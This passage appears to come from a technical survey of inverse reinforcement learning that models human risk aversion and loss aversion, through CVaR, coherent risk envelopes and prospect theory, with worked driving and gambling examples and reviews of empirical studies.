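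Some researchers do draw inferences about the operator, as in the simulation study *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026). A model of her beliefs could complement the newer systems by correcting her commands before the robot takes over. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes guidance from vision-language models as too coarse to capture what happens when a robot's hand touches something. The transfer rule works on single movements, but it needs an accurate model of the real machine. Reddy and colleagues could use the game's own simulator, but the forces between a gripper and a jar are much harder to predict.

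## Modelling aversion to risk

A person can know the odds of every result and still not choose the action with the lowest average cost (negative reward). Suppose a driver can merge into a gap or wait for a larger one. If she merges, there is a 0.1 probability that the gap closes and the cars collide, which costs her 10. Otherwise merging costs nothing. Waiting always costs 2. Merging costs only 1 on average, but she judges each action by its average cost over the worst fifth of cases. For merging, half of those cases are collisions, so this average is 5, and she waits.

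A risk-neutral learner models the driver as comparing average losses. On average, waiting is better than merging only if a tenth of the loss from a collision is more than 2, so the learner infers from her decision to wait that a collision would mean a loss of more than 20. A helper relying on this estimate would accept a loss of 15 to spare her a certain loss of 10.

As at the wet rocks, allowing for noise does not help. If she chooses noisily with $\beta$ = 1, a risk-neutral learner infers a collision cost of 20 + 30/$\beta$, where $\beta$ is now the value the learner assumes. This is always above 20.

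### The average over the worst cases

The driver's rule is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For an uncertain cost $Z$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of worst cases,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_r \Big\{ r + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-r,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

For merging with $\alpha$ = 0.2, the minimum is at $r$ = 0 and equals 1/0.2 = 5. A simpler definition, the average of all costs at or above the 80th percentile, works only for continuous costs. Here the 80th percentile is zero, so that definition would average every cost and give 1.

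At $\alpha$ = 1, CVaR is the average cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost. The driver waits whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. So even given the collision cost, a learner could infer from her waiting only that $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

CVaR belongs to a larger class, the coherent risk measures, which come from finance. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

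- If one option costs no more than another whatever happens, it is no riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost to an option raises its risk by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying every cost by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two uncertain costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

The last condition rewards diversification. A driver who judges risk by the worst tenth of cases rates the risk of one merge at 10, but that of two independent merges at 11 rather than 20, because they rarely both go wrong.

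Every coherent risk measure can be written as the worst average over a set of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is called the risk envelope. If it contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution, she considers only the worst outcome. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it really is. Our driver's envelope therefore includes every collision probability from 0 to 50%, and the worst of these, 50%, gives the average of 5.

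### Known odds and doubtful odds

If the driver knows that the chance of a collision is 10%, the envelope expresses how heavily she weighs bad outcomes. If she doesn't know the chance, it can express what she thinks the chance might be. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

Singh and colleagues illustrate ambiguity aversion with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People offered 10 dollars for drawing a red ball prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still do when the prize is for black. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because that urn cannot hold fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones. But someone who thinks it could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and assumes the worst for each bet, values either bet on it at 4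 dollars, compared with 5 for the first urn.

Expected utility theory, the older economic account of risk aversion, keeps one set of probabilities and transforms the outcomes instead. A driver might treat a cost $C$ as $e^{kC}$, so that large costs count disproportionately. With $k$ = 0.44, she finds merging as bad as a certain cost of 5, just as the CVaR driver does. The two drivers differ when all the costs change by the same factor.

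| Cost of a collision | Cost of waiting | Merging, by CVaR | Merging, by the exponential scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 95 |

The CVaR driver waits in all three cases. The other driver merges when the stakes are small, but would accept a sure loss of almost 95 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this kind of result more generally in 2000, and Singh and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid curved utility functions. Such functions also cannot explain the Ellsberg choices, because the prizes are the same for both urns.

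Coherent measures have the opposite weakness, because they require the same caution at every scale, although a person might reasonably ignore the risk of losing a pound and insure against losing a house. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead draws on behavioural models of risk such as prospect theory.

### How choices narrow the envelope

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that infers the envelope from behaviour without assuming in advance that the person uses CVaR or any other particular coherent measure.

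Suppose the driver is now following another car at a distance of $d$ car lengths. If the car in front brakes, this costs her $(10-d)^2$. If it keeps going, she falls behind, which costs $d^2$. The true chance of braking is 10%, so a risk-neutral driver would stay one length behind. She stays three lengths behind. A learner that knows the costs but not her envelope reasons as follows:

1. At the start, her envelope could include any chance of braking from 0 to 100%.
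2. Three lengths can be her best choice only if there is a chance of braking in her envelope at which no slightly longer or shorter distance would have a lower average cost. The only such chance is 30%.
3. At 30%, her average cost is 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9 = 21. Because she judges a distance by its worst average, no chance in her envelope can give more than 21. Every chance above 30% would, so the learner removes them all.

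With more than two possible events, many distributions can pass the second step. The learner then uses the one with the highest average cost, so that it never removes a distribution that belongs in the envelope. Finding it means solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. The estimate shrinks with more observations, and it always contains the true envelope if the driver chooses perfectly.

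Singh and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually predicts the person's actions exactly if the costs are strictly convex in her actions and the observations cover the relevant situations densely. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20 observations.

Requiring perfect choices is a serious weakness. If the driver once drifts to two car lengths through inattention, the same steps remove every chance above 20%. Nothing she does later can restore them, and her usual three lengths no longer fits any envelope available to the learner.

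### When the costs are unknown too

If the costs are unknown, the learner represents them as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close and falling behind. The average cost then depends on products of probabilities and weights, which makes the problem hard to solve directly, so the method treats each product as a single unknown.

Suppose the probability of braking is 0.3 and the weights are 0.4 for being too close and 0.6 for falling behind. Multiplying the probability of braking by each weight gives 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to the original 0.3. Multiplying the weight for being too close by the probabilities of braking and not braking gives 0.12 and 0.28, which add up to the original 0.4. The sums match the original values because the probabilities add up to one and the learner scales the weights to do the same.

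The recovery is approximate because the linear program does not require its unknowns to be genuine products. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the different estimates of the weights agree closely. In a simulation with three features and 200 observations, the estimates clustered near the true weights.

### Planning over several stages

A driver usually has to allow for more than one uncertain event. Singh and colleagues assume that she applies her risk measure at each stage to the cost of that stage plus her evaluation of everything after it. This keeps her judgements consistent over time, but it can make her far more cautious than she would be if she applied the measure once to the total cost.

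Suppose a crash costs 100 and happens only if two things go wrong in turn, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance of a crash is 1%, so the average cost over the worst fifth of cases is 5. Applying the same rule stage by stage gives 50 after the first mishap and 25 at the start. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) describes a decision problem with a coherent risk measure applied stage by stage as essentially a robust MDP, in which the planner prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a set.

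Observing several stages also leaves the learner with incomplete data. The driver prepares for whatever the car in front might do and reacts once it acts, but the learner observes only her reaction to what actually happened. Majumdar and colleagues first infer the unobserved reactions. When the driver looks several events ahead, those reactions depend on further unobserved plans, and the calculation becomes intractable.

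Singh and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and learn only how far in each face lies, together with the cost weights. They find the values that make the observed choices most probable under a version of the noisy-rational model:

$$\tau_t(u) = \rho\Big(C_t(u) - \log \sum_{u'} \exp(-\tau_{t+1}(u'))\Big), \qquad \Pr(u) \propto \exp(-\beta\,\tau_t(u))$$

Here $\tau_t(u)$ is the risk-adjusted cost of manoeuvre $u$ at stage $t$, and $C_t(u)$ is the cost of the stage itself. This is the undiscounted soft Bellman equation for costs, with a risk measure in place of the average. It allows for occasional careless actions, but the estimate is no longer certain to contain the true envelope.

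### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested this version on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 0.3, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

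Each person drove for about a minute to get used to the simulator, a minute to provide training data for the model and a minute to provide test data. The leading car behaved identically for everyone in the last two phases. The baseline was a risk-neutral learner that fitted the same cost features and also looked two manoeuvres ahead, but averaged over the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower than the baseline's. It predicted their relative speed better for nine of the ten. The gains were largest for the more cautious drivers. Singh and colleagues describe three participants in detail:

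| | Most cautious driver | Driver who often braked early | Risk-neutral driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred view of the leading car | Braking is 50–85% likely | Braking is very unlikely, acceleration uncertain | No clear bias |
| Reduction in distance error | 22.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| Reduction in speed error | 23.1% | 14.3% | −0.3% |

The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car on average, and the risk-neutral one about three. At one point, when the cautious driver was unusually close, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to braking, the right response. The baseline gave more probability to manoeuvres that would have brought the cars even closer. The baseline did clearly better in four segments of the cautious driver's test drive, mostly when the cars were five or six lengths apart and little was at stake.

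For the driver who often braked early, the baseline made a mistake like the one in the merging example. It gave weights of 0.19 to getting too close and 0.23 to falling too far behind, while the risk-sensitive model gave 0.07 and 0.64. But for the most cautious driver, the baseline's weight on getting too close was lower than the risk-sensitive model's. The study shows that the risk-sensitive model makes better predictions, but it can't show that the model's inferred weights are more accurate, because nobody knows the participants' true weights.

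It also does not establish that the better predictions came from modelling risk aversion. The baseline had to use the true probabilities, which the participants had never seen. A risk-neutral model with one mistaken belief about the leading car might have done as well, but Singh and colleagues did not test one. The most cautious driver's inferred range for braking, 50–85%, excludes the true 30%, so caution about correctly known odds cannot explain it. The early braker's envelope is also puzzling, because uncertainty about whether the leading car will accelerate is not an obvious reason to brake.

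The average error in sideways position fell by about 11%, about as much as the error in distance, although Singh and colleagues think the risk lay mainly in the leading car's changes of speed. So part of the gain may simply come from using a more flexible model.

### Choosing informative situations

Many observations add nothing to the estimated envelope. If our driver keeps three lengths behind every day, the first day's observation lets the learner remove the chances above 30%, and later days remove nothing more. None of them show whether her envelope reaches down to zero. Testing that requires a situation in which the worse outcome is that the car in front does not brake.

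In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the learner influence what happens to the person. For example, a robot driving the car in front can choose its manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, the learner simulates many random responses and works out the direction in which each would cut the envelope. It is then more likely to choose manoeuvres whose cuts would differ most from the useful ones it has already made. The calculation is quick because a cut's direction depends only on the costs, and the learner does not have to solve for the cut's exact position.

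Chen and colleagues compared active sampling with ordinary sampling on six randomly generated systems, with 30 runs of 100 steps on each. Ordinary sampling often converged quickly too, but in some runs a series of redundant observations slowed it down. Active sampling reduced the prediction error faster on average and varied less from run to run.

Their evidence from human driving is much weaker. People changed their driving style between sessions, so the researchers did not compare the two methods directly, but looked back at one continuous drive in which the manoeuvres had been random. The most informative moment came when the participant kept up a high speed for about four seconds while closing on the car in front. The active method would have only slightly favoured making the leading car accelerate then, with a probability of 42%, against 38% for keeping a steady speed.

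The method also assumes that the envelope stays fixed. If the car ahead keeps doing unusual things because they are informative, the driver following it may well change her expectations of what it will do next.

### Money already earned

The second condition for coherence, that a fixed cost changes the risk by exactly its own amount, implies that money a person has already won or lost should not affect her next gamble. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, question this. Someone with nothing might take a certain 50 euros over a gamble that pays either 150 or nothing, but take the gamble if she already has 1,000. Their model, presented at a conference in 2025, returns to curved utility and applies it to the total reward:

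$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big]$$

A straight $U$ describes a risk-neutral person. If $U$ flattens as the total grows, she is risk-averse, and if it steepens, she seeks risk.

The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step game with money at stake, given different amounts collected so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount. A model based only on future costs, such as the driving model, cannot reproduce this. The sample was small and the answers were hypothetical, but the effect appeared even in a very short game.

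Lazzati and Metelli's learner must be given the reward and infers only $U$. They leave learning both to later work.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) considers rewards that can vary for the same action in the same state. An ordinary learner matches only average rewards, so it cannot distinguish a fixed reward from a gamble with the same average. The paper's method looks for a distribution of rewards under which the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learned policy to exceed any given total. But the researchers choose the risk measure beforehand, usually CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. The method can therefore learn how variable the rewards are, but not the person's attitude to that variability.

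### When caution and cost look the same

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in their model, attitude to risk has no effect on behaviour when each action has only one possible result. Watching someone in a predictable environment therefore reveals nothing about how she would handle a gamble.

Chance does not always separate the two either. Compare the driver in the merging example, for whom a collision costs 10, with a risk-neutral driver for whom it costs 50:

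| Chance of a collision | Value of merging to the cautious driver | Value to the risk-neutral driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 |

The two drivers behave identically whenever the chance of a collision is 20% or less, whatever the penalty for waiting. Hardly anyone merges when the risk is higher, so observing years of ordinary driving would not distinguish them. But when a helper has to choose between a guaranteed minor collision and a delay with a penalty of 15, the right choice depends on which driver it is helping.

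A learner that can set the odds has an advantage here. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the learner design the probabilities and ask the person what she would do. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure. Under some technical conditions, for any two candidates, some question distinguishes them. Randomly chosen questions eventually identify the right candidate, and in simulations well-designed questions did so much faster. The true pair has to be on the list, and Cheng and colleagues say that whether coherent risk measures can be identified in IRL more generally is largely unresolved.

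Caution can also look like a false belief. A driver who wrongly believes that the chance of a collision is 50% assigns merging a loss of 5, just as the cautious driver does. To distinguish them, the learner needs a choice in which the gap staying open is the worse outcome. Suppose braking early wastes time if the gap stays open, for a loss of 4, and has no loss if the gap closes. The mistaken driver assigns braking early a loss of 2. The cautious driver assigns it a loss of 4, because the gap stays open in all of her worst fifth of cases. If the alternative has a loss of 3, only the mistaken driver will brake early.

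A driver who waits because she misjudges the odds would merge if she were given reliable figures. A driver who waits because she distrusts the odds might merge too. A driver who already knows the odds and gives more weight to bad outcomes would still wait.

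## Loss aversion and reference points

Those models depend on the size and odds of a loss, but not on what the person regards as a loss. People often judge an outcome against a reference point, a level they treat as normal. A 2% pay rise is good news to someone who expected nothing and bad news to someone who expected 5%. Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky combined the two ideas in prospect theory in 1979. Most IRL researchers who use the theory start from the 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory.

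### Value and probability weighting

The theory replaces the reward of an outcome $x$ with a value that depends on the reference point $x_0$:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} (x-x_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge x_0 \\ -\lambda\,(x_0-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < x_0 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of loss aversion. An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 gives diminishing sensitivity, so the step from 0 to 100 matters more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. This makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses.

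The theory also distorts probabilities:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\kappa}}{\big(p^{\kappa} + (1-p)^{\kappa}\big)^{1/\kappa}}$$

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give the usual values as $\lambda$ = 2.25 and $\alpha$ = 0.88, with $\kappa$ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1% chance of a gain is weighted as if it were 5.5%, and a 50% chance as if it were 42%.

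If a gamble has several possible gains, each gain's weight is $w$(the chance of doing at least that well) minus $w$(the chance of doing better). With a 20% chance of 100 and a 60% chance of 50, the 100 gets a weight of 0.26, more than its real chance, and the 50 gets 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35, much less than its real chance. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. For each option, the person multiplies each outcome's value by its weight and adds the results, then chooses between the options using the noisy-rational formula.

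### One bet, described in two ways

Suppose a woman has 100 and already counts it as her own. Someone offers her an even bet to win 150 or lose 100. To isolate the reference point and loss aversion, let $\alpha$ = 1 and leave the probabilities undistorted, with $\lambda$ = 2 and $\beta$ = 0.04. The bet is worth

$$0.5 \times 150 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 100 = -25$$

and refusing is worth 0, so she accepts about 27% of the time.

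Now suppose she has nothing yet, and can take either 100 for sure or an even chance of 250 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same as before, but she now sees each one as a gain or as no change. The gamble is worth 125 to her and the sure payment 100, so she gambles 73% of the time.

A risk-neutral learner given the correct $\beta$ calculates that gambling is better by 25 on average in both cases. To explain why she usually refuses the first bet, it infers a dislike of gambling worth 50. From the second choice, it infers no dislike. If it pools equal numbers of both choices, it infers a dislike of 25 and predicts that she will gamble half the time, which is wrong in each case. Adjusting $\beta$ does not help, because a model based only on final amounts predicts the same rate of gambling for both choices.

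The gap does not depend on the simplified numbers. With all the usual parameter values and the same $\beta$, she would gamble 28% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

A helper that knows about her loss aversion still has to decide what to do about it, and her choices are the same whether it is a mistake or a real preference. If she would agree on reflection that only the final amounts matter, the helper should gamble for her in both cases. If losing 100 really does upset her twice as much as winning 100 pleases her, she is right to refuse, and $\lambda$ is part of what she wants.

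### Where the reference point comes from

The simplest assumption is that people compare outcomes with the status quo, though Waldner and colleagues note that they may also compare them with what they have received before or with what they expect. The description of a choice can matter too. Drivers may accept different risks when they think of hurrying as gaining time than when they think of it as avoiding lateness.

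The reference point can also be the best available alternative. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge a partly finished answer by how far it falls short of the best way to continue. On this view, a reviewer may prefer a line of reasoning that she expects to succeed, even if it has achieved nothing so far. Their training method therefore treats her preference as reflecting regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, rather than the reward collected so far.

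The table shows how the reference point affects the woman's choice between a sure 100 and an even chance of 250 or nothing, with $\lambda$ still equal to 2.

| What she compares the outcomes with | Reference point | How often she gambles | Dislike of gambling inferred by a risk-neutral learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having nothing | 0 | 73% | 0 |
| The 100 she regards as hers | 100 | 27% | 50 |
| The gamble's average, which she had come to expect | 125 | 38% | 37.5 |
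| The best result on offer | 250 | 88% | −25 (a liking) |

A learner that models loss aversion correctly but uses the wrong reference point makes similar mistakes. If it knows that $\lambda$ is 2 but assumes that she always counts the 100 as hers, it will infer a liking for gambling worth 50 from the second description of the bet. The error also changes with context. She may treat her salary as settled but last week's bonus as a windfall, and a learner that uses a single reference point will mistake this for a difference in her tastes.

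Estimating the reference point together with $\lambda$ is difficult. For reference points between 0 and 100, the gamble beats the sure payment by

$$25 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - 1)\,x_0$$

so $\lambda$ = 2 with a reference point of 100 produces exactly the same choices as $\lambda$ = 3 with a reference point of 50. The learner needs a different bet to separate them. If the gamble pays 160 or 60 instead, the first woman sees 60 as a loss and gambles 40% of the time, while the second sees only gains and gambles 60% of the time.

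Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ cancels when every outcome is a loss, so researchers need gambles that mix gains and losses to estimate it. If the chooser is noisy, $\lambda$ does affect choices between losses, but its effect is the same as that of a higher $\beta$, so a loss-averse person looks more precise when choosing between two losses.

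Whether a gamble mixes gains and losses depends on the person's reference point. *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, a 2018 review, suggests that people may use more than one reference point at once and that the status quo is not necessarily neutral. A single reference point $x_0$ cannot represent someone who is both relieved to have avoided a loss and disappointed to have missed a gain.

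### Riders who wait for a lower price

Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar were early to build prospect theory into IRL, in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They apply the value function to surprises. Each time the person acts, she compares the reward plus the discounted value of the next state with the value $Q$ that she had assigned to the action. In their experiments, $Q$ settles where her weighted surprises average zero:

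$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v\big(r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\Big] = 0$$

Here $v$ is the prospect-theory value function with its reference point at zero surprise. The learner fits the parameters of $v$ to the recorded choices. The usual value function is infinitely steep at the reference point when $\alpha$ is below 1, so Ratliff and Mazumdar use a slightly smoothed version.

For the woman's bet, with $\lambda$ = 2, the equation gives $Q$ = −16.7, compared with 0 for refusing. If we add the 100 to every outcome, it gives 83.3, compared with 100 for the sure payment. The gamble is worse by 16.7 in both cases, so the model predicts that she will gamble 34% of the time however we describe the choice. As with the coherent risk measures, adding a fixed amount to every outcome doesn't change the predicted choice. The model can represent someone who minds bad surprises more than she enjoys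 good ones, but not how her choices depend on what she already regards as hers.

The main example is a passenger in Washington, D.C., at five in the morning who can take a ride now or wait for a lower price. Ratliff and Mazumdar used two weeks of real price data, recorded every three minutes in November 2016, to estimate how prices move. A fare at 2.2 times the normal price has a 45% chance of falling to a lower band by the next reading. Waiting has a small penalty, the ride becomes less satisfying the longer the passenger waits, and she has to take it at the last step. The expected reward of riding is positive at 1.0 and 1.4 times the normal price and negative at 1.8 and 2.2 times.

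The passengers were simulated, and the more loss-averse ones were more likely to take the ride at once. The learned parameters reproduced the probabilities of each passenger's actions with an average error of about 0.01. But the researchers gave the algorithm all the rewards, along with $\beta$ and the discount factor. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can find parameters that explain how a passenger treats gains and losses when it already knows what a ride is worth to her.

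In a separate test on a grid, the learner wrongly assumed that an agent following prospect theory had an exponential value function, which bends the same way for gains and losses. The average error in the predicted behaviour rose from 0.015 to 0.054, although the learner still found the agent's most likely path. A learner can therefore predict an agent's most likely path while misdescribing its attitude to losses.

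### Two people leaving a room

In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) tried to infer rewards and probability distortions together. A Markov game is an MDP with more than one decision-maker. In their example, two simulated people must leave a room by different doors without colliding, so each has to predict what the other will do.

The simulated people reason to a limited depth. A level-1 person assumes the other will make way for her, and a level-2 person assumes the other is a level-1 person who will push ahead. Both distort probabilities as prospect theory describes. The level-1 person underweights the high probability that the other will yield, so she becomes more careful. The level-2 person overweights the low probability that the other will yield, so she becomes bolder. Two level-1 people therefore collided less often with the distortion than without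 it, while two level-2 people did worse.

From 100 simulated pairs of walks, the learner inferred 25 reward values for each person, along with how strongly that person distorted probabilities and how deeply they reasoned. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a standard IRL method. The learner also identified the depth of reasoning correctly in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other.

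It is unclear how much of this improvement came from prospect theory, because the standard method also left out the limited depth of reasoning and treated the other person's path as known. The study also did not test loss aversion, because its mathematics required every reward to be positive, so even a collision counted as a small gain. Knowing about the bias may not make the task easy, since the prospect theory bias was the only one simulated by Chan and colleagues that did not aid inference.

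### Robots that expect people to play safe

A robot that works beside people often knows the rewards and needs to predict what those people will choose. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared the noisy-rational model with cumulative prospect theory in this setting.

In an online study by Kwon and colleagues, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time, and the researchers varied how long people had to decide and whether they knew the odds. Most people stopped in every condition, although accelerating was better on average at 5%. The noisy-rational model can never give the worse of two actions a probability above one half, so it could not reproduce this result. Both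 models fitted equally well at 95%, where stopping was the better choice. When the options were far apart in value, people chose the better one in 93% of trials.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In a laboratory study with ten people, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that used the noisy-rational model kept reaching for the cups for the unstable tower and got in the way. With the prospect-theory model, people finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance ($p$ < 0.05 for both). Participants also felt the work was more efficient, but their preference for this robot was not quite statistically significant.

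This is good evidence that a robot benefits from expecting people to play safe, but weaker evidence for prospect theory. With the usual parameter values and a reference point of zero, the theory predicts that most people will choose the unstable tower. This is because people in the theory overweight the 20% chance of success, which makes the gamble worth 15.7 to them and the sure 20 points worth 14.0. If people regard the 20 points as already theirs, the same parameter values predict that most will choose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues kept the reference point at zero and fitted the other parameters. In the online version of the task, they fitted and scored both models on the same choices, which favours the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that their model could overfit when data are scarce.

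The robot's model also requires known rewards and odds. If someone chooses the stable tower because falling cups embarrass her, the fitted model will represent this preference as an attitude to risk.

### Comparing uncertain robot behaviour

Preference learning usually asks people to compare two definite outcomes, such as two recorded robot paths, but a real robot's action can turn out in several ways. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person compares two actions with uncertain results and the learner assumes that she judges each action by its average result.

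A simulated robot moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It could choose one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene. Five features described each result: how close the robot came to anyone, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and the number of collisions. The true reward gave these features weights of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25, respectively.

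Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some averaged the outcomes, some followed prospect theory with the usual parameter values, and some had stronger biases, with $\lambda$ = 3. One learner assumed that users averaged the outcomes, and the other estimated the feature weights and the prospect-theory parameters together.

Suppose a collision occurs in one of the 50 simulated runs and counts as a loss. Under the study's weighting function, the second kind of user gives it a weight of about 8% instead of 2%. Loss aversion multiplies this by 2.25, so the collision counts almost nine times as heavily as it would in a plain average, ignoring diminishing sensitivity. An averaging learner can fit this behavior only by inferring a much larger penalty for collisions. But if collisions occur in half the runs, the same user counts them only about twice as heavily as a plain average would, so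 no single penalty fits both scenes.

Tung and colleagues scored the learners on new scenes by regret, the difference in value between the action the user would have chosen and the action the learner chose. When the user averaged outcomes, the averaging learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner had unnecessary parameters to estimate. For both kinds of biased user, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better and kept improving with more comparisons, while the averaging learner's regret stayed higher.

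The score does not fully show what the better learner inferred. It measures how well the learner chooses by the user's standards, so a learner can score well by copying her attitude to risk along with her reward. Tung and colleagues suggest that their learner can separate the two, but they do not report how close its feature weights were to the true ones. The biased users also followed the same theory as the learner, and the researchers leave tests with real people for later.

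### Prospect theory in language-model training

Developers also use prospect theory to train language models, but for a different purpose. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from people's labels of single answers as desirable or undesirable. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the "outcome" is

$$z = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

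which measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under an earlier copy of the model. Training tries to raise $z$ above a reference point for desirable answers and push it below for undesirable ones. A prospect-theory value function determines how strongly each answer affects the model.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) also account for how people distort probabilities. They prove that clipping, which popular training methods use to limit the influence of words whose probability has changed a lot, is a special case of a sampling rule derived from this distortion. They build a similar rule into other methods. In tests on following instructions, models trained on fresh answers beat a strong competitor 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed set of answers did. Training on the fixed set with the new rule closed this gap.

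These results show that the formulas can improve training, but not that they describe the people who gave the feedback. The method takes the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and does not estimate any individual's $\lambda$ or reference point. The value function shapes the loss that training minimises and does not recover a person's reward.

### How large and how stable is loss aversion?

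The usual value of 2.25 comes from the 1992 study, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between hypothetical lotteries. In their published meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Their 2021 version gives a median of 1.69, with 94% of the estimates above 1. It also describes two earlier meta-analyses with lower results, 1.49 for consumers' choices between brands and 1.31 for a reanalysis of experiments with mixed gambles.

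Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that social scientists have kept believing in it despite evidence to the contrary. As an example, Gal writes in *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy* (Scientific American) that price increases do not affect consumers more than price cuts do. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, consider Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their broader message worthwhile.

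Mrkva and colleagues (2020) argued that loss aversion is real but depends on circumstances. According to FORRT's page on *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a later attempt to replicate their work had mixed results. The original procedure again produced loss aversion, but five further studies with 2,001 people, which presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, showed none for small amounts.

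Estimates of loss aversion also depend on who is sampled. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. About half the participants were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70–90% of people were loss averse. In these surveys, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain part of the difference. This correlation also makes loss aversion harder to dismiss as a simple failure to calculate.

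A learner should therefore estimate $\lambda$ for each person instead of assuming the usual value. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally, and so has a 73% chance of accepting the even bet to win 150 or lose 100. A learner that assumes $\lambda$ = 2.25 predicts only an 18% chance, and so infers a liking for gambling worth 62.5. This error is larger than the risk-neutral learner's error of 50 with a loss-averse person.

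The same dispute exists outside the laboratory, most famously over taxi drivers. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They concluded that drivers aim for a daily income and treat anything less as a loss. A driver with a target of $200 would stop after eight hours at $25 an hour but work ten hours at $20. An IRL learner whose model left out the target would infer that the driver values her free time more on busy days.

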